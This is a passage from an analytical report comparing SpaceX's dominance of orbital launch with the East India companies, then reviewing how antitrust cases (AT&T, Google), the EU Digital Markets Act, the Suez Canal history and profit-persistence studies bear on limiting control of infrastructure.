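The Danish king controlled a single place, whereas the East India companies tried to control a route, the sea passage between Europe and Asia around the Cape of Good Hope. They combined a legal monopoly at home with force abroad. In 1600 the English crown gave the English East India Company the sole right to English trade with the East Indies. The charter also allowed the Company to make treaties, govern territory, run courts and wage war (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026, *Outsourcing the final frontier*). The monopoly bound only English subjects, so the Company had to compete with or fight the Portuguese, Dutch and French ships that sailed the same route.

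The British state took back what it had granted in stages.

| Year | Step | Trade monopoly | Power to govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | Royal charter | Begins | Begins |
| 1773 | Regulating Act | Continues | Government appoints a Governor-General |
| 1784 | India Act | Continues | Ministers supervise more closely |
| 1813 | Charter Act | Ends for India, continues for China | Continues |
| 1833 | Charter Act | Ends for China | Continues |
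| 1858 | Crown takes over in India | Already ended | Ends |
| 1874 | Company dissolved | – | – |

The East India Company lost its control of trade before it lost its power to govern. The trade dispersed among many private merchants, and by 1840 a Liverpool merchant could send his own ships to Calcutta and Canton. Farmers in Bengal still paid their taxes to the Company. Its power to govern passed whole to the Crown in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of the previous year, so the people it had ruled saw a turnover of control rather than a dispersal.

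The Regulating Act came 173 years after the charter, a delay Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute to the state's dependence on the Company. The Company lent to the government and bought its debt. When a banking crisis in 1772 made lenders reluctant to lend the Company more, leading figures in Britain came to think it too important to fail. The Company also bought political support. In 1693 an inquiry found it guilty of bribery after it had paid £1,200 a year to prominent MPs and ministers. Marcuzzi and Terzi add that when MPs rejected a proposal to put the Company under the Crown, nearly a quarter of them held its stock. In 1783 the government tried to replace the Company's rulers in India with a council chosen by ministers, but the bill failed in the House of Lords and the government fell. The milder act of 1784 passed with the Company's consent.

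Foreign rivalry made England more dependent on its East India company. England had chartered the company partly to stop the Dutch from monopolising the spice trade, and weakening the company would have helped the Dutch. The Dutch company, the VOC, even steered its government's foreign policy. After its men killed employees of the English company at Ambon, in what is now Indonesia, the VOC resisted a settlement for decades, though the two governments had common enemies and wanted better relations.

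Control can also cost more than it earns. The VOC spent more and more on governing territory, which did little for its trade, and it was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state nationalised it in 1795. The fort in the earlier example paid for itself only because it cost less than the extra toll. Unlike the Danish toll, the English company's privileges had an expiry date, which weakened its position. Each time the charter came up for renewal, as it did in 1813 and 1833, Parliament could bargain without having to start a dispute.

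### SpaceX and the Cape route

Marcuzzi, a historian, and Terzi, an economist, argue that rocket launch is reproducing this pattern. To measure it, they compare SpaceX's share of all the mass sent into orbit with each East India company's share of outbound tonnage on the Cape route in its best decade. The shipping data come mainly from the economic historian Jan de Vries's reconstruction of the trade up to 1795. The launch data come from unpublished work by Terzi and a colleague, who identified the maker of each rocket and weighted each rocket by the mass it carried.

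Marcuzzi and Terzi found that SpaceX carried less than a tenth of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in 2014. By 2025 it carried nearly 80 per cent of the world total and 94 per cent of the American total. The university's summary, *SpaceX's hold over orbit matches East India Company's grip on maritime trade* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), gives the world share as around 75 per cent in one place and nearly 80 in another. It also describes the 94 per cent as a share of launches, although the paper clearly gives it as a share of mass. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2025) found that SpaceX carried out just under 85 per cent of American launches in 2023.

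The summary gives peak shares of 100 per cent for the Portuguese in the 1570s, 19 per cent for the French in the 1750s, and 72 per cent for both the Dutch in the 1710s and the English in the 1820s. According to the notes to the paper's chart, the Dutch figure covers only the VOC's own tonnage, while the English figure covers all British trade with Asia. Private merchants had been trading with India for years by the 1820s, so the English company's own share must have been below 72 per cent. On this measure SpaceX is slightly ahead of the VOC and further ahead of the English company than the summary suggests.

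These shares alone are weak evidence of how long SpaceX's position will last. The Cape route went from one Portuguese carrier to several competing companies, then to Dutch dominance, then to British, so the data show both heavy concentration and large changes in who held it. American launch has a shorter history of the same kind. In the 1960s and 1970s no company made more than half of American launches in any year. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, which regularly had 60 to 80 per cent of the domestic market until SpaceX overtook it in 2017. O'Connor and Curlee observe that one company has dominated almost continuously since 2006, though the company has changed, which this report classes as turnover.

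SpaceX won its position by solving a problem that had kept rockets expensive for half a century. A reusable rocket costs a great deal to develop and pays off only if it flies often, but at high prices too few customers wanted launches. SpaceX created the demand itself by building Starlink, which needed thousands of satellites. Flying often lowered its costs and helped its engineers learn how to lower them further, while Starlink's income paid for further launches and improvements. As in the fort example, revenue from the passage strengthens the controller's hold on it, but SpaceX does this by improving its own route rather than by making rivals' routes worse.

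### How far the comparison holds

Much of the mass SpaceX carries is its own. In 2025, 72 per cent of its launches were for Starlink. If Starlink's share of SpaceX's mass was the same, Starlink made up about 58 per cent of everything sent into orbit, payloads for SpaceX's customers 22 per cent and payloads on all other rockets 20 per cent. SpaceX would then have carried about 53 per cent of the mass that wasn't Starlink. Starlink flights are probably heavier than average. If they carried 85 per cent of SpaceX's mass, SpaceX's share of the non-Starlink mass would be only 38 per cent.

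That is much lower than 80 per cent, but it overstates the competition SpaceX faces, because the other rockets include China's, which carry mostly Chinese satellites and are no real option for an American company. Among American rockets alone, the same adjustment leaves SpaceX with between 70 and 81 per cent of the mass that isn't Starlink. The fact that SpaceX launches its own satellites does little to weaken the historical comparison, because the East India companies also filled their ships with goods they had bought themselves.

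Customers have benefited considerably from reusable rockets. Marcuzzi and Terzi put the average cost of sending a kilogram to low orbit at about $15,000 in the early 2000s and less than $4,000 by 2025. In this respect SpaceX looks much better than the Danish crown, since Christian IV's toll made Baltic trade more expensive and gave shippers nothing in return. But SpaceX hasn't continued to cut its prices. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026), the price of a flight on Falcon 9, its main rocket, rose from around $54 million in 2013 to roughly $74 million. General inflation accounts for most or all of that rise, but SpaceX's costs have been falling, so it is presumably keeping the savings, as one would expect when the alternatives are poor.

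Availability is now a bigger problem for customers than price. Reuters reported in August 2026 that at least seven spacecraft companies had heard that Falcon 9 was fully booked until 2028 or 2029. Starlink's share of Falcon 9 missions had risen from 54 per cent in 2020 to about 79 per cent. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over further government contracts and outside customers.

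This is a different danger from a toll. Denmark earned nothing from a ship that stayed at home, so it had a reason to keep the toll bearable. SpaceX gives up the profit from flying its own satellites whenever it sells a flight to someone else. Suppose a rocket full of Starlink satellites would earn SpaceX $100 million more than the satellites cost to build and operate. SpaceX would then turn away a customer offering $74 million, even if the flight cost it only $20 million. It would not need to wish its customers any harm to do this, but many of them compete with Starlink, so it has little reason to regret the result.

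The shortage may be temporary. Reuters' sources blamed it on the move from Falcon 9 to Starship, a much larger rocket designed to be fully reusable. If Starship flies often, there could be room for everyone. But SpaceX intends to use it to launch more Starlink satellites and eventually up to a million satellites that would serve as AI data centres. It has also promised NASA a Moon lander that will need dozens of refuelling flights and tests. One satellite executive told Reuters that he did not know why Musk would offer Starship to everyone at a low price.

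SpaceX's competitors were struggling in August. New Glenn, the reusable rocket of Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, had exploded on its launch pad in May and would not fly again before the end of the year. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan had not flown since February because of a booster fault, which also delayed Amazon's Leo, the satellite network most likely to challenge Starlink. Rocket Lab, second to SpaceX in number of launches, was still developing its larger rocket, Neutron. The Next Web's *SpaceX is crowding rivals off the rockets they depend on* adds that Europe's efforts to build a competitor, including a $3.1 billion merger of satellite businesses, have struggled to match Starlink's scale.

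One bad year doesn't prove much about the rocket launch market. SpaceX, founded in 2002, took 15 years to reach half of American launches, and Rocket Lab took 12 years from its founding to its first successful launches. Rocket Lab is also copying part of SpaceX's method by buying the satellite operator Iridium for $8 billion, which will give it its own satellites to launch. Its chief executive says he wants everyone to be able to launch, because the company also sells parts to other satellite makers. Marcuzzi and Terzi cite an estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead, and they accept that innovation could unseat it in the longer run. They worry more about the rules and habits that could become established in its favour in the meantime. Ten years is a long wait for a start-up with a finished satellite and no way to launch it, but it is much shorter than the Sound toll lasted. It is harder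 to say whether such a lead could shut rivals out for good.

The analogy is weakest on legal control. The East India Company had armies and ruled territory months by sea from London. SpaceX launches from American soil and needs a federal licence to do so, under a system Congress created in 1984. Officials could stop a launch by withholding the licence, without using military force.

Marcuzzi and Terzi would reply that the government has the power but may not dare to use it. When President Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts during a quarrel with Musk in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which the United States relied on to reach the International Space Station. Neither carried out his threat. Each could hurt the other, so SpaceX had more leverage over the government than an ordinary contractor has, though less than the East India Company had over its creditors.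 American law increases the dependence because it generally requires the government to buy launches from American providers. The rule is meant to protect national security, but with Vulcan and New Glenn both grounded, it left the government with fewer alternatives to SpaceX.

### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

International law adds little to this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declares space free for all states to explore and use, and forbids any state to claim it as territory. It allows private companies to operate there, but makes each state responsible for what its companies do and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. The United States, which depends on SpaceX more than any other government does, is therefore also responsible for controlling it.

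The treaty doesn't regulate who may buy a launch. It doesn't limit a company's market share, require a company to carry competitors' satellites, or regulate prices. The freedom of access it grants belongs to states and protects them from other states' territorial claims, so a Brazilian satellite company that can't get a place on Falcon 9 has no claim under the treaty. Marcuzzi and Terzi add that no international body has jurisdiction over commercial disputes in space and that the treaty has no mechanism for enforcing its principles.

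They call the result a legal vacuum like the one in which the chartered companies worked. That description is too strong for launch, since rockets leave from the ground, where national law applies in full, but it fits orbits and the Moon better. Starlink has about 10,000 satellites in orbit and plans for 42,000, and these take up orbital positions and radio frequencies that later entrants would need. The treaty forbids states to appropriate space by using or occupying it. One could argue that a large enough fleet does this in practice, but no court has the authority to settle the question.

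Rival groups of states have begun to fill the gap in rules for the Moon. A 2015 US law lets American citizens sell resources they extract in space. Under the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles with 67 signatories by mid-2026, such extraction isn't national appropriation, and operators may set up "safety zones" around their sites. China and Russia have not signed and are promoting their own lunar programme. The sites likely to have ice are close together near the Moon's poles, so a safety zone there could work as a chokepoint even if nobody formally owned the ground.

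The treaty that ended the Sound toll was much more specific. It stated which country would give up which charge, when and at what price. The shipping nations could negotiate it because they all used the same strait and Denmark was willing to sell. A comparable agreement on rocket launch would have to require a launch company to accept outside customers on fair terms, and the United States would have to agree to this for a company it regards as an advantage over China.

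## How law limits control: regulation, break-up, nationalisation and treaties

The shipping nations paid Denmark to give up the Sound toll because no court could order it to. Most firms that control infrastructure, however, are subject to a government that can give such orders. The effect of an order depends on which layer of control it covers: ownership, operation, the power to deny access, or standard-setting.

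### What each legal tool takes away

The mildest tool is a duty to give access. Common carriage obliges a firm to serve every customer on reasonable terms and without unfair discrimination, as railways and telephone companies have long had to do. The essential facilities doctrine requires a firm to share a facility with competitors that need it and can't build a substitute. In 1912 the US Supreme Court let a group of railways keep the bridges and terminals that trains used to cross the Mississippi at St Louis, but required the group to admit other railways on equal terms.

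Compulsory licensing requires a patent holder to let others use its invention, either for a reasonable fee or for free. A break-up makes a company sell or spin off part of its business. That increases the number of companies, but users gain a choice only if the separated parts compete for the same customers. Expropriation transfers the system to the state, and a treaty can limit what a state does with a system it holds.

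| Tool | What the controller loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access duty | Part of its power to deny access | Ownership, operation and most of its say over standards |
| Compulsory licensing | The power to stop others using its inventions | Its own network, and the choice of who connects to it |
| Break-up | The parts it must give up | Full control of the rest |
| Expropriation | Usually all four layers, which pass to the state | Compensation, if the state pays any |
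| Treaty | The powers the state signs away, often the power to refuse passage | Ownership and operation |

### AT&T from 1913 to the break-up

The American telephone company AT&T was subject to all of these legal tools except treaties. Its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies sprang up. By 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T refused to connect most of them to its long-distance lines, bought many of them, and in 1909 took control of Western Union, the main telegraph company.

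In December 1913, while the government was considering an antitrust case against AT&T, company vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general. He offered to sell AT&T's Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies without official approval, and let independents connect to AT&T's long-distance lines. In return, the government left the rest of the company alone. The Kingsbury Commitment required AT&T to give rivals only limited access to its network. AT&T still didn't have to connect its local customers with those of a rival in the same town, so a shopkeeper who wanted to be reachable by everyone there needed two telephones. The limit on buying competitors did not last. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the regulator approved them, and the regulator approved nearly all of AT&T's.

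The US government took over the telephone network for a year from August 1918. The Post Office was formally in charge, but AT&T's managers continued to run the system, and the Post Office let rates rise. When the government handed the network back in 1919, AT&T's position was intact.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. AT&T's local companies bought nearly everything from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. The settlement of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric, but in return AT&T had to license its existing patents without royalties and stay out of almost every business except regulated communications.

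### What the free patents did

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied the effect of the 1956 decree on later inventions. The decree required the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) to license all its existing patents, including those unrelated to telephones. The study matched these patents with comparable ones from other owners and compared how much later inventors built on each group.

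According to a summary of the 2017 version by Watzinger and colleagues, the measure was citations, the references that new patents make to earlier ones, over the five years after the decree. The comparison group matters because citations change for many reasons. Suppose that both groups received 100 citations a year before the decree, and that afterwards the Bell patents received 105 and the others 90. Bell's patents would have gained only 5 per cent on their own past, but they would have received about 17 per cent more citations than if they had followed the comparison group.

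The working paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), also estimates that the decree increased innovation by 17 per cent, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. The published version found that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications, the industry that the lawsuit was about.

The most likely explanation is that a lack of customers, rather than patents, kept competitors out of telephone equipment. A small company could now use Bell's inventions to design a better switch, but the local telephone companies that might have bought it still belonged to AT&T, which had its own manufacturer. Outside telecommunications, a company with a good product could sell to customers with no connection to Bell.

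The free licences may not fully explain the increase elsewhere. The decree also kept Bell out of most other industries, so a start-up that built on a Bell patent knew that Bell would not become a competitor. The study's comparison shows the combined effect of the licences and this restriction on those patents, and a licensing order that left the patent holder free to enter every market might have a smaller effect.

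### The break-up and the mergers that followed

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, and on 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and its laboratories, and was allowed to enter computing.

The local wires were the chokepoint, because a long-distance competitor such as MCI could reach its customers only through them. In a hypothetical example, a local company earns 3 cents for connecting a call to any long-distance carrier, and AT&T earns another 7 cents if it carries the call. If AT&T owns the local company, it gains 7 cents whenever a bad connection drives a caller from MCI to AT&T. After the separation, the local company earns 3 cents whichever carrier the caller chooses. The settlement also required the local companies to give every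 long-distance carrier equal access, and the separation left them with much less reason to evade that duty.

AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about 55 per cent ten years later. Control over long-distance service dispersed because callers had gained several independent carriers. The break-up also divided local service among seven companies, but each had a territory to itself, so a household in Chicago still had only one local telephone company.

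Many of the separated companies later merged again. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed local and long-distance companies into each other's markets. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven regional companies, bought two of the others in 1997 and 1999, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. It bought another regional company in 2006. Two more of the seven had become part of Verizon, which also bought MCI. By the end of 2006, the eight companies left by the 1984 break-up had merged into three.

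These mergers show that companies separated by a break-up can recombine within about twenty years unless the law continues to forbid it. But today's AT&T does not have the old company's monopoly, because mobile networks and cable companies now sell the same service to many of its customers. The break-up gave competitors time to establish themselves, and some of the resulting dispersion of control lasted after the legal separation ended.

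The 1996 Act required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. A customer of one competitor sued Verizon, claiming it had discriminated against that competitor. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that Verizon's failure to share its network was not an antitrust violation. The Court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine.

### The case against Google Search

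The main current test of American law is the government's case against Google over internet search. Google Search is a borderline example of critical infrastructure, since a country could manage for a while without it, but the case raises the same question as AT&T's about how to loosen a dominant network's hold. The federal government and many states sued in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that accompany it.

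The case concerned defaults, the search engines preset in browsers and phones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which draws on the court's findings, Google was paying $26.3 billion a year by 2021 to be the exclusive default. That was almost four times all its other search costs combined. These contracts covered the access points used for about half of American searches. Users can change the default, but the court found that they rarely do, and some don't know there is one.

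The contracts also affected search quality. A search engine improves by recording which results people click on, and better results bring more users, whose clicks improve it further. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. The court thought Apple was capable of building a search engine, but Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, which left it little reason to try.

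Google replies that people choose it. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), a Google vice-president, points out that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla testified that they featured Google for its quality. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google's appeal describes winning such customers as "what competition on the merits looks like". The court accepted that the contracts were not the only reason for Google's dominance. The contracts could still do harm, since a firm can have the best product and also pay to prevent anyone from catching up. But the existence of other causes did affect the remedy, because the court required stronger proof of causation for more drastic measures.

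The government had asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban it from paying distributors for search. In September 2025 he refused both requests. He prohibited exclusive contracts and required that distributors be free to change their default every year. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of part of its search index and some of its data on users' behaviour, and supply them with search results and text adverts for five years. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its queries. The limit then falls, to give competitors a reason to build their own systems.

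These orders reach the access layer, but Google keeps Chrome, its index, its ranking system and its right to pay for defaults. Those payments could undo much of what the orders achieve. If Google can earn $10 a year from each user of a phone and a rival can earn $6, the rival can't offer the phone's maker more than $6 per user. Google can offer slightly more, win the default without an exclusivity clause, and keep nearly $4. It can do the same again next year. Mehta recognised this danger but worried that banning the payments would hurt the firms that receive them and damage related markets. He said he might reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

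Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026, and the federal government and a group of states followed in February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). The government is no longer asking for the sale of Chrome. It wants the appeals court to find that Mehta should first have decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban, and only then weighed the harm to others. The states say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

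In the meantime, the existing remedies have barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether they work. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta complained about how long the preparations for sharing data and search results were taking.

A second case, about the software that sells advertising space on websites, also ended without a break-up when Judge Leonie Brinkema declined on 2 September 2026 to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she ordered Google to connect its tools to an open industry standard and to let publishers take their data elsewhere, with six years of outside supervision. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both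 judges found Google guilty and then left it with its competitive weapons. He works for an institute that filed briefs on the government's side, but the 1956 decree supports his concern, because it also gave rivals access to a dominant firm's technology and left the firm in control of the route to customers.

### What the Digital Markets Act has changed

The European Union tried to avoid long cases of this kind by setting companies' duties in advance. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. By April 2026 it covered seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, including Google Search, Apple's App Store and WhatsApp. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users change defaults easily and open some features of their systems to competitors. The first duties took effect in March 2024.

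Some of the clearest evidence concerns personal data. Gatekeepers now need a user's consent before they combine data from different services. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that for some gatekeepers more than 45 per cent of users refuse, and in some situations up to 90 per cent do. Before the law, many of these users presumably gave up data they would have withheld if asked.

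Choice screens, which ask users to pick a browser instead of giving them a default, have helped small companies. Mozilla said that daily users of Firefox on iPhones doubled in Germany and France, and the company behind the Aloha browser reported a 250 per cent rise in new users. These are the companies' own figures, and high growth from a low base can leave a market much as it was. A browser that grows from 1 per cent of users to 2 per cent still leaves its rivals with 98 per cent.

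Progress on opening up operating systems has been uneven. Apple received 102 requests for access to features of its devices between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22 requests. Google's public portal showed 57 requests by March 2026, and Google had released no solutions for any of them. Messaging services can now exchange messages with WhatsApp, and more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, use the new rights to move data, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026).

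The Commission concludes from this evidence that digital markets have become fairer and more open. However, it is assessing a law that it proposed and enforces, and the figures are better evidence of what users and competitors can now do than of whether any gatekeeper has lost its position. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, agrees that people have more choice but says the companies circumvent the rules too often.

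The EU also faces litigation, even though it set out gatekeepers' duties in advance. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million in two cases and specified how the company must share search data and open its Android system to competing AI assistants. Google has appealed against those specifications and asked the court to suspend them until it rules.

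### The Suez Canal

A company held the Suez Canal under a contract, a treaty governed who could pass, and a government eventually took the canal over. In the 1850s Egypt's ruler granted the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps a concession for a company to build the canal and run it for 99 years after it opened. It opened in November 1869, so Egypt was due to receive it in November 1968. The British government bought the Egyptian ruler's 44 per cent share of the company in 1875, and British troops occupied Egypt in 1882.

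The Convention of Constantinople, signed by nine powers in 1888, declared the Suez Canal open to merchant ships and warships of every flag, in war and in peace. The Suez Canal Company kept its concession and continued to collect the tolls. The convention restricted the power to deny access, but in practice only when the state with troops at the canal chose to comply. Britain kept enemy ships out during both world wars. Egypt later stopped ships bound for Israel, and continued to do so after the UN Security Council called on it to stop in 1951.

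The last British troops left in June 1956. On 26 July, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, President Nasser nationalised the canal company. He promised its shareholders the market price of their shares. Britain and France protested, but the convention guaranteed passage, not private ownership, and Egypt was still letting ships through. They also expected that Egypt could not run the canal. In September most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it left, with the old company's encouragement. Egypt used its own pilots, hired others, and kept the traffic moving.

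Israel attacked at the end of October, and British and French forces landed a few days later. Egypt closed the canal, which the operation was supposed to secure, by sinking ships in it. Britain then ran short of oil and foreign currency. The United States opposed the attack and would not support a loan to defend the pound until Britain gave way. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, although their forces were winning on the ground, and had withdrawn by Christmas.

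The canal reopened in 1957 under Egyptian management. Egypt reaffirmed the convention and in 1958 agreed to pay the shareholders. Britain and France had gone to war over a concession that had twelve years left. They could probably have captured the whole canal, but to use it they would have had to protect 160 kilometres of waterway inside a hostile country while relying on American goodwill for money.

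### Weak authorities, delay and capture

Law can limit a controller only if somebody can enforce it. In the Suez crisis of 1956, no court could compel Egypt, Britain or France, and the result depended on American financial power. Inside a country the government is normally stronger than any firm, but it may need the firm too much to act, as Britain did with the East India Company. The US Defense Department twice tried to protect AT&T for this reason. It relied on the company for weapons work in the 1950s and urged the Justice Department to drop the antitrust case filed in 1949. That case ended in a mild decree in 1956. In 1981 the defence secretary made a similar request, but the official in charge of antitrust refused, and AT&T settled within a year.

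Even a strong authority takes years to enforce the law. Google first paid Apple for exclusivity in 2005, and a court found the arrangement illegal in 2024. If an unlawful practice earns a firm $1 billion a year, and a court ends it after ten years and fines the firm $3 billion, the firm is still $7 billion ahead and keeps whatever lead it built over its rivals. American government suits over monopolies usually seek court orders rather than fines, although rivals and customers can sue separately for three times their losses. Judge Brinkema cited such private suits as a further reason for Google to comply.

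The regulator may also come to protect the firm it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler gave the best-known account of it in 1971. If a rule is worth $100 million a year to one company and costs ten million customers $10 each, the company will pay for lawyers, studies and lobbyists, while hardly any customers will write to object. The regulator hears mostly from the company, relies on it for technical information, and may hire from it.

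The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T from 1934, sometimes acted as this account predicts. In 1955 it supported AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to stop people nearby from hearing the conversation. It accepted that the cup could harm the telephone system. A court overturned the decision the next year. MCI applied in 1963 to build a private line between Chicago and St Louis and waited six years for approval.

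A more sympathetic explanation is that the commission wanted cheap local telephone service, which AT&T's long-distance profits helped pay for. A competitor that took only the profitable routes threatened the low local prices that the public valued. The commission also changed course, allowing customers in 1968 to connect other companies' equipment to AT&T's network and licensing more long-distance competitors by the 1970s. Capture is therefore a tendency that courts, other agencies and new officials can reverse, though here the commission protected AT&T's monopoly for more than thirty years before it began to open the market.

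### What firms do before a judgment

Defenders of antitrust law reply that judgments are a poor measure of its strength, because firms change their behaviour to avoid them. AT&T made the Kingsbury Commitment before any court had ruled against it. In 1969, a few months after the government sued IBM, then the dominant computer maker, the company announced that it would sell software separately from its machines. By the time the government dropped the suit in 1982, an independent software industry was well established. IBM had other reasons for the change, so the lawsuit may be only part of the cause.

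The DMA provides more recent examples. Apple redesigned its browser choice screen during an investigation, and the Commission closed the case without a fine. The Commission also says it has evidence that its monitoring has deterred gatekeepers from some harmful practices. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a practice that never began leaves little trace. Still, court records probably understate the effect of law, because they leave out the cases in which a firm's lawyers persuaded it not to try a practice.

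The effect of a legal threat depends on what the firm fears. After the 2024 ruling, while the court could still order it to sell Chrome, Google proposed most of the limits on exclusive contracts that Judge Mehta later adopted, and offered to extend them to its AI products. It did not offer to share its data or to stop paying to be the default search engine.

Firms can also respond by hiding what they do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google trained employees not to create "bad" evidence and systematically destroyed internal messages, including for several years after being told to preserve them. The prospect of a lawsuit changed what its staff wrote down, but the payments to Apple continued.

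## How economic competition limits control: entry, falling profits and pre-emption

Economists who doubt that governments need to break up monopolies often argue that competitors will erode them without government action. A controller that charges far more than its costs makes an unusually high profit, which draws other firms into the market. Prices then fall, and the controller's customers gain an alternative. Entry takes time and money, but higher profits should attract more entrants.

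Economic competition limits control only where rivals can enter the market. Nobody could have dug a second Sound, however much the Danish toll earned. But a rival with enough money can build its own refineries, rockets or data centres.

### How fast high profits fall

The economist Dennis Mueller made the argument testable with a simple model of a firm's profits:

$$\pi_t = \alpha + \lambda \pi_{t-1} + \mu_t$$

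Here $\pi_t$ is the firm's excess profit in year $t$, which is its rate of profit minus the normal rate. A fraction $\lambda$ of last year's excess carries over into this year. The firm's lasting advantages add a constant $\alpha$ each year, and $\mu_t$ is a random shock that averages zero. Without the shocks, excess profit settles at $\alpha/(1-\lambda)$, the level at which it no longer changes from year to year, and the gap between excess profit and that level shrinks each year to a fraction $\lambda$ of what it was the year before.

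Suppose two firms start 8 percentage points above the normal rate and both have $\lambda = 0.5$, but only one has a lasting advantage.

| Year | Excess profit if α = 0 | Excess profit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Long run | 0 | 4 |

Competition works equally fast on both firms, but the first loses its whole advantage and the second loses only half. A low $\lambda$ therefore means only that profits reach their long-run level quickly. That level may be high, so entry may not remove a controller's advantage.

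Mueller (1986), in *Profits in the Long Run*, used data on the 1,000 largest American manufacturers in 1950 and 1972 and found lasting differences in profitability. The firms with persistently high profits had high market shares and sold products that customers could tell apart from their rivals'. Two decades may be too short for competition to erode high profits, so Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the “Very” Long Run*, extended the period to 50 years. She also included large companies that had disappeared during that time, since a study of survivors alone might find persistence only because it leaves out the firms that competition drove out of business.

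Her sample had 85 companies that lasted from 1950 to 1999 and 72 that did not. Among the survivors, the third with the highest initial profits started 47 per cent above the norm, and the model projected that they would end up 35 per cent above it. If the typical company earned 6 per cent on its assets, the return for these firms would have fallen from about 8.8 per cent to 8.1 per cent. The top third of the companies that disappeared fell much further, from 45 per cent above the norm to 9 per cent above it.

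The average $\lambda$ for the top survivors was 0.36, so less than 5 per cent of a temporary gain would remain after three years. Competition removed only about a quarter of their excess profit, most of it within a few years, so their profits stayed high. This pattern came mainly from a minority of firms. Only 22 of the 85 survivors had a long-run profit clearly above the norm by the usual statistical test, as did nine of the 72 others. Some of those nine may have disappeared because a buyer wanted a profitable company.

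Gschwandtner had to leave out many firms whose profits showed no clear tendency to return to any level, because the formula for long-run profit is undefined when $\lambda$ is 1. She reports that including all the survivors would not have changed the results much. Her average $\lambda$ for survivors, 0.34, is lower than the 0.49 Mueller found, and she suggests that competition grew stronger after 1970, when the United States began to import much more.

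Estimates of how persistent profits are depend heavily on the statistical method. *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, which covers 156 American companies over the same 50 years, found that the profits of 46 per cent of them had not converged on the norm by the standard method, compared with nearly 70 per cent by another. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, combined the results of 36 papers and found a "mediocre" degree of persistence. He also found signs that journals favour papers that report persistence, so the published estimates are probably somewhat too high.

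Profit is an imperfect measure of control. Exclusion from SWIFT hurt Iran, although SWIFT is a cooperative of banks and isn't run to maximize profit. A firm can also earn high profits from a popular brand without being able to cut anyone off from something they need. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether entry removes a commercial advantage than on whether it removes the power to deny access.

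### How long market leaders last

Market share reflects control more closely than profit does, but economists had no agreed standard for how long a leader must last to count as persistent. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, addressed this by calculating how long leaders would last if being the leader had no effect on later changes in market share.

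In his benchmark the gap between the leader and the runner-up follows a random walk, so a narrow gap is as likely to widen as to close. Leads can still last surprisingly long. If two people toss a fair coin 20 times, one scoring a point for each head and the other for each tail, there is a 35 per cent chance that one of them never falls behind, which someone watching only the score might mistake for skill.

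Sutton collected annual market shares for the main firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to photocopiers, between 1974 and 1999. Japan suited the study because its firms rarely merged, and these industries had only one merger among leading firms. He then simulated how often the runner-up should overtake the leader, after adjusting for large firms' shares moving by more percentage points than small firms' do.

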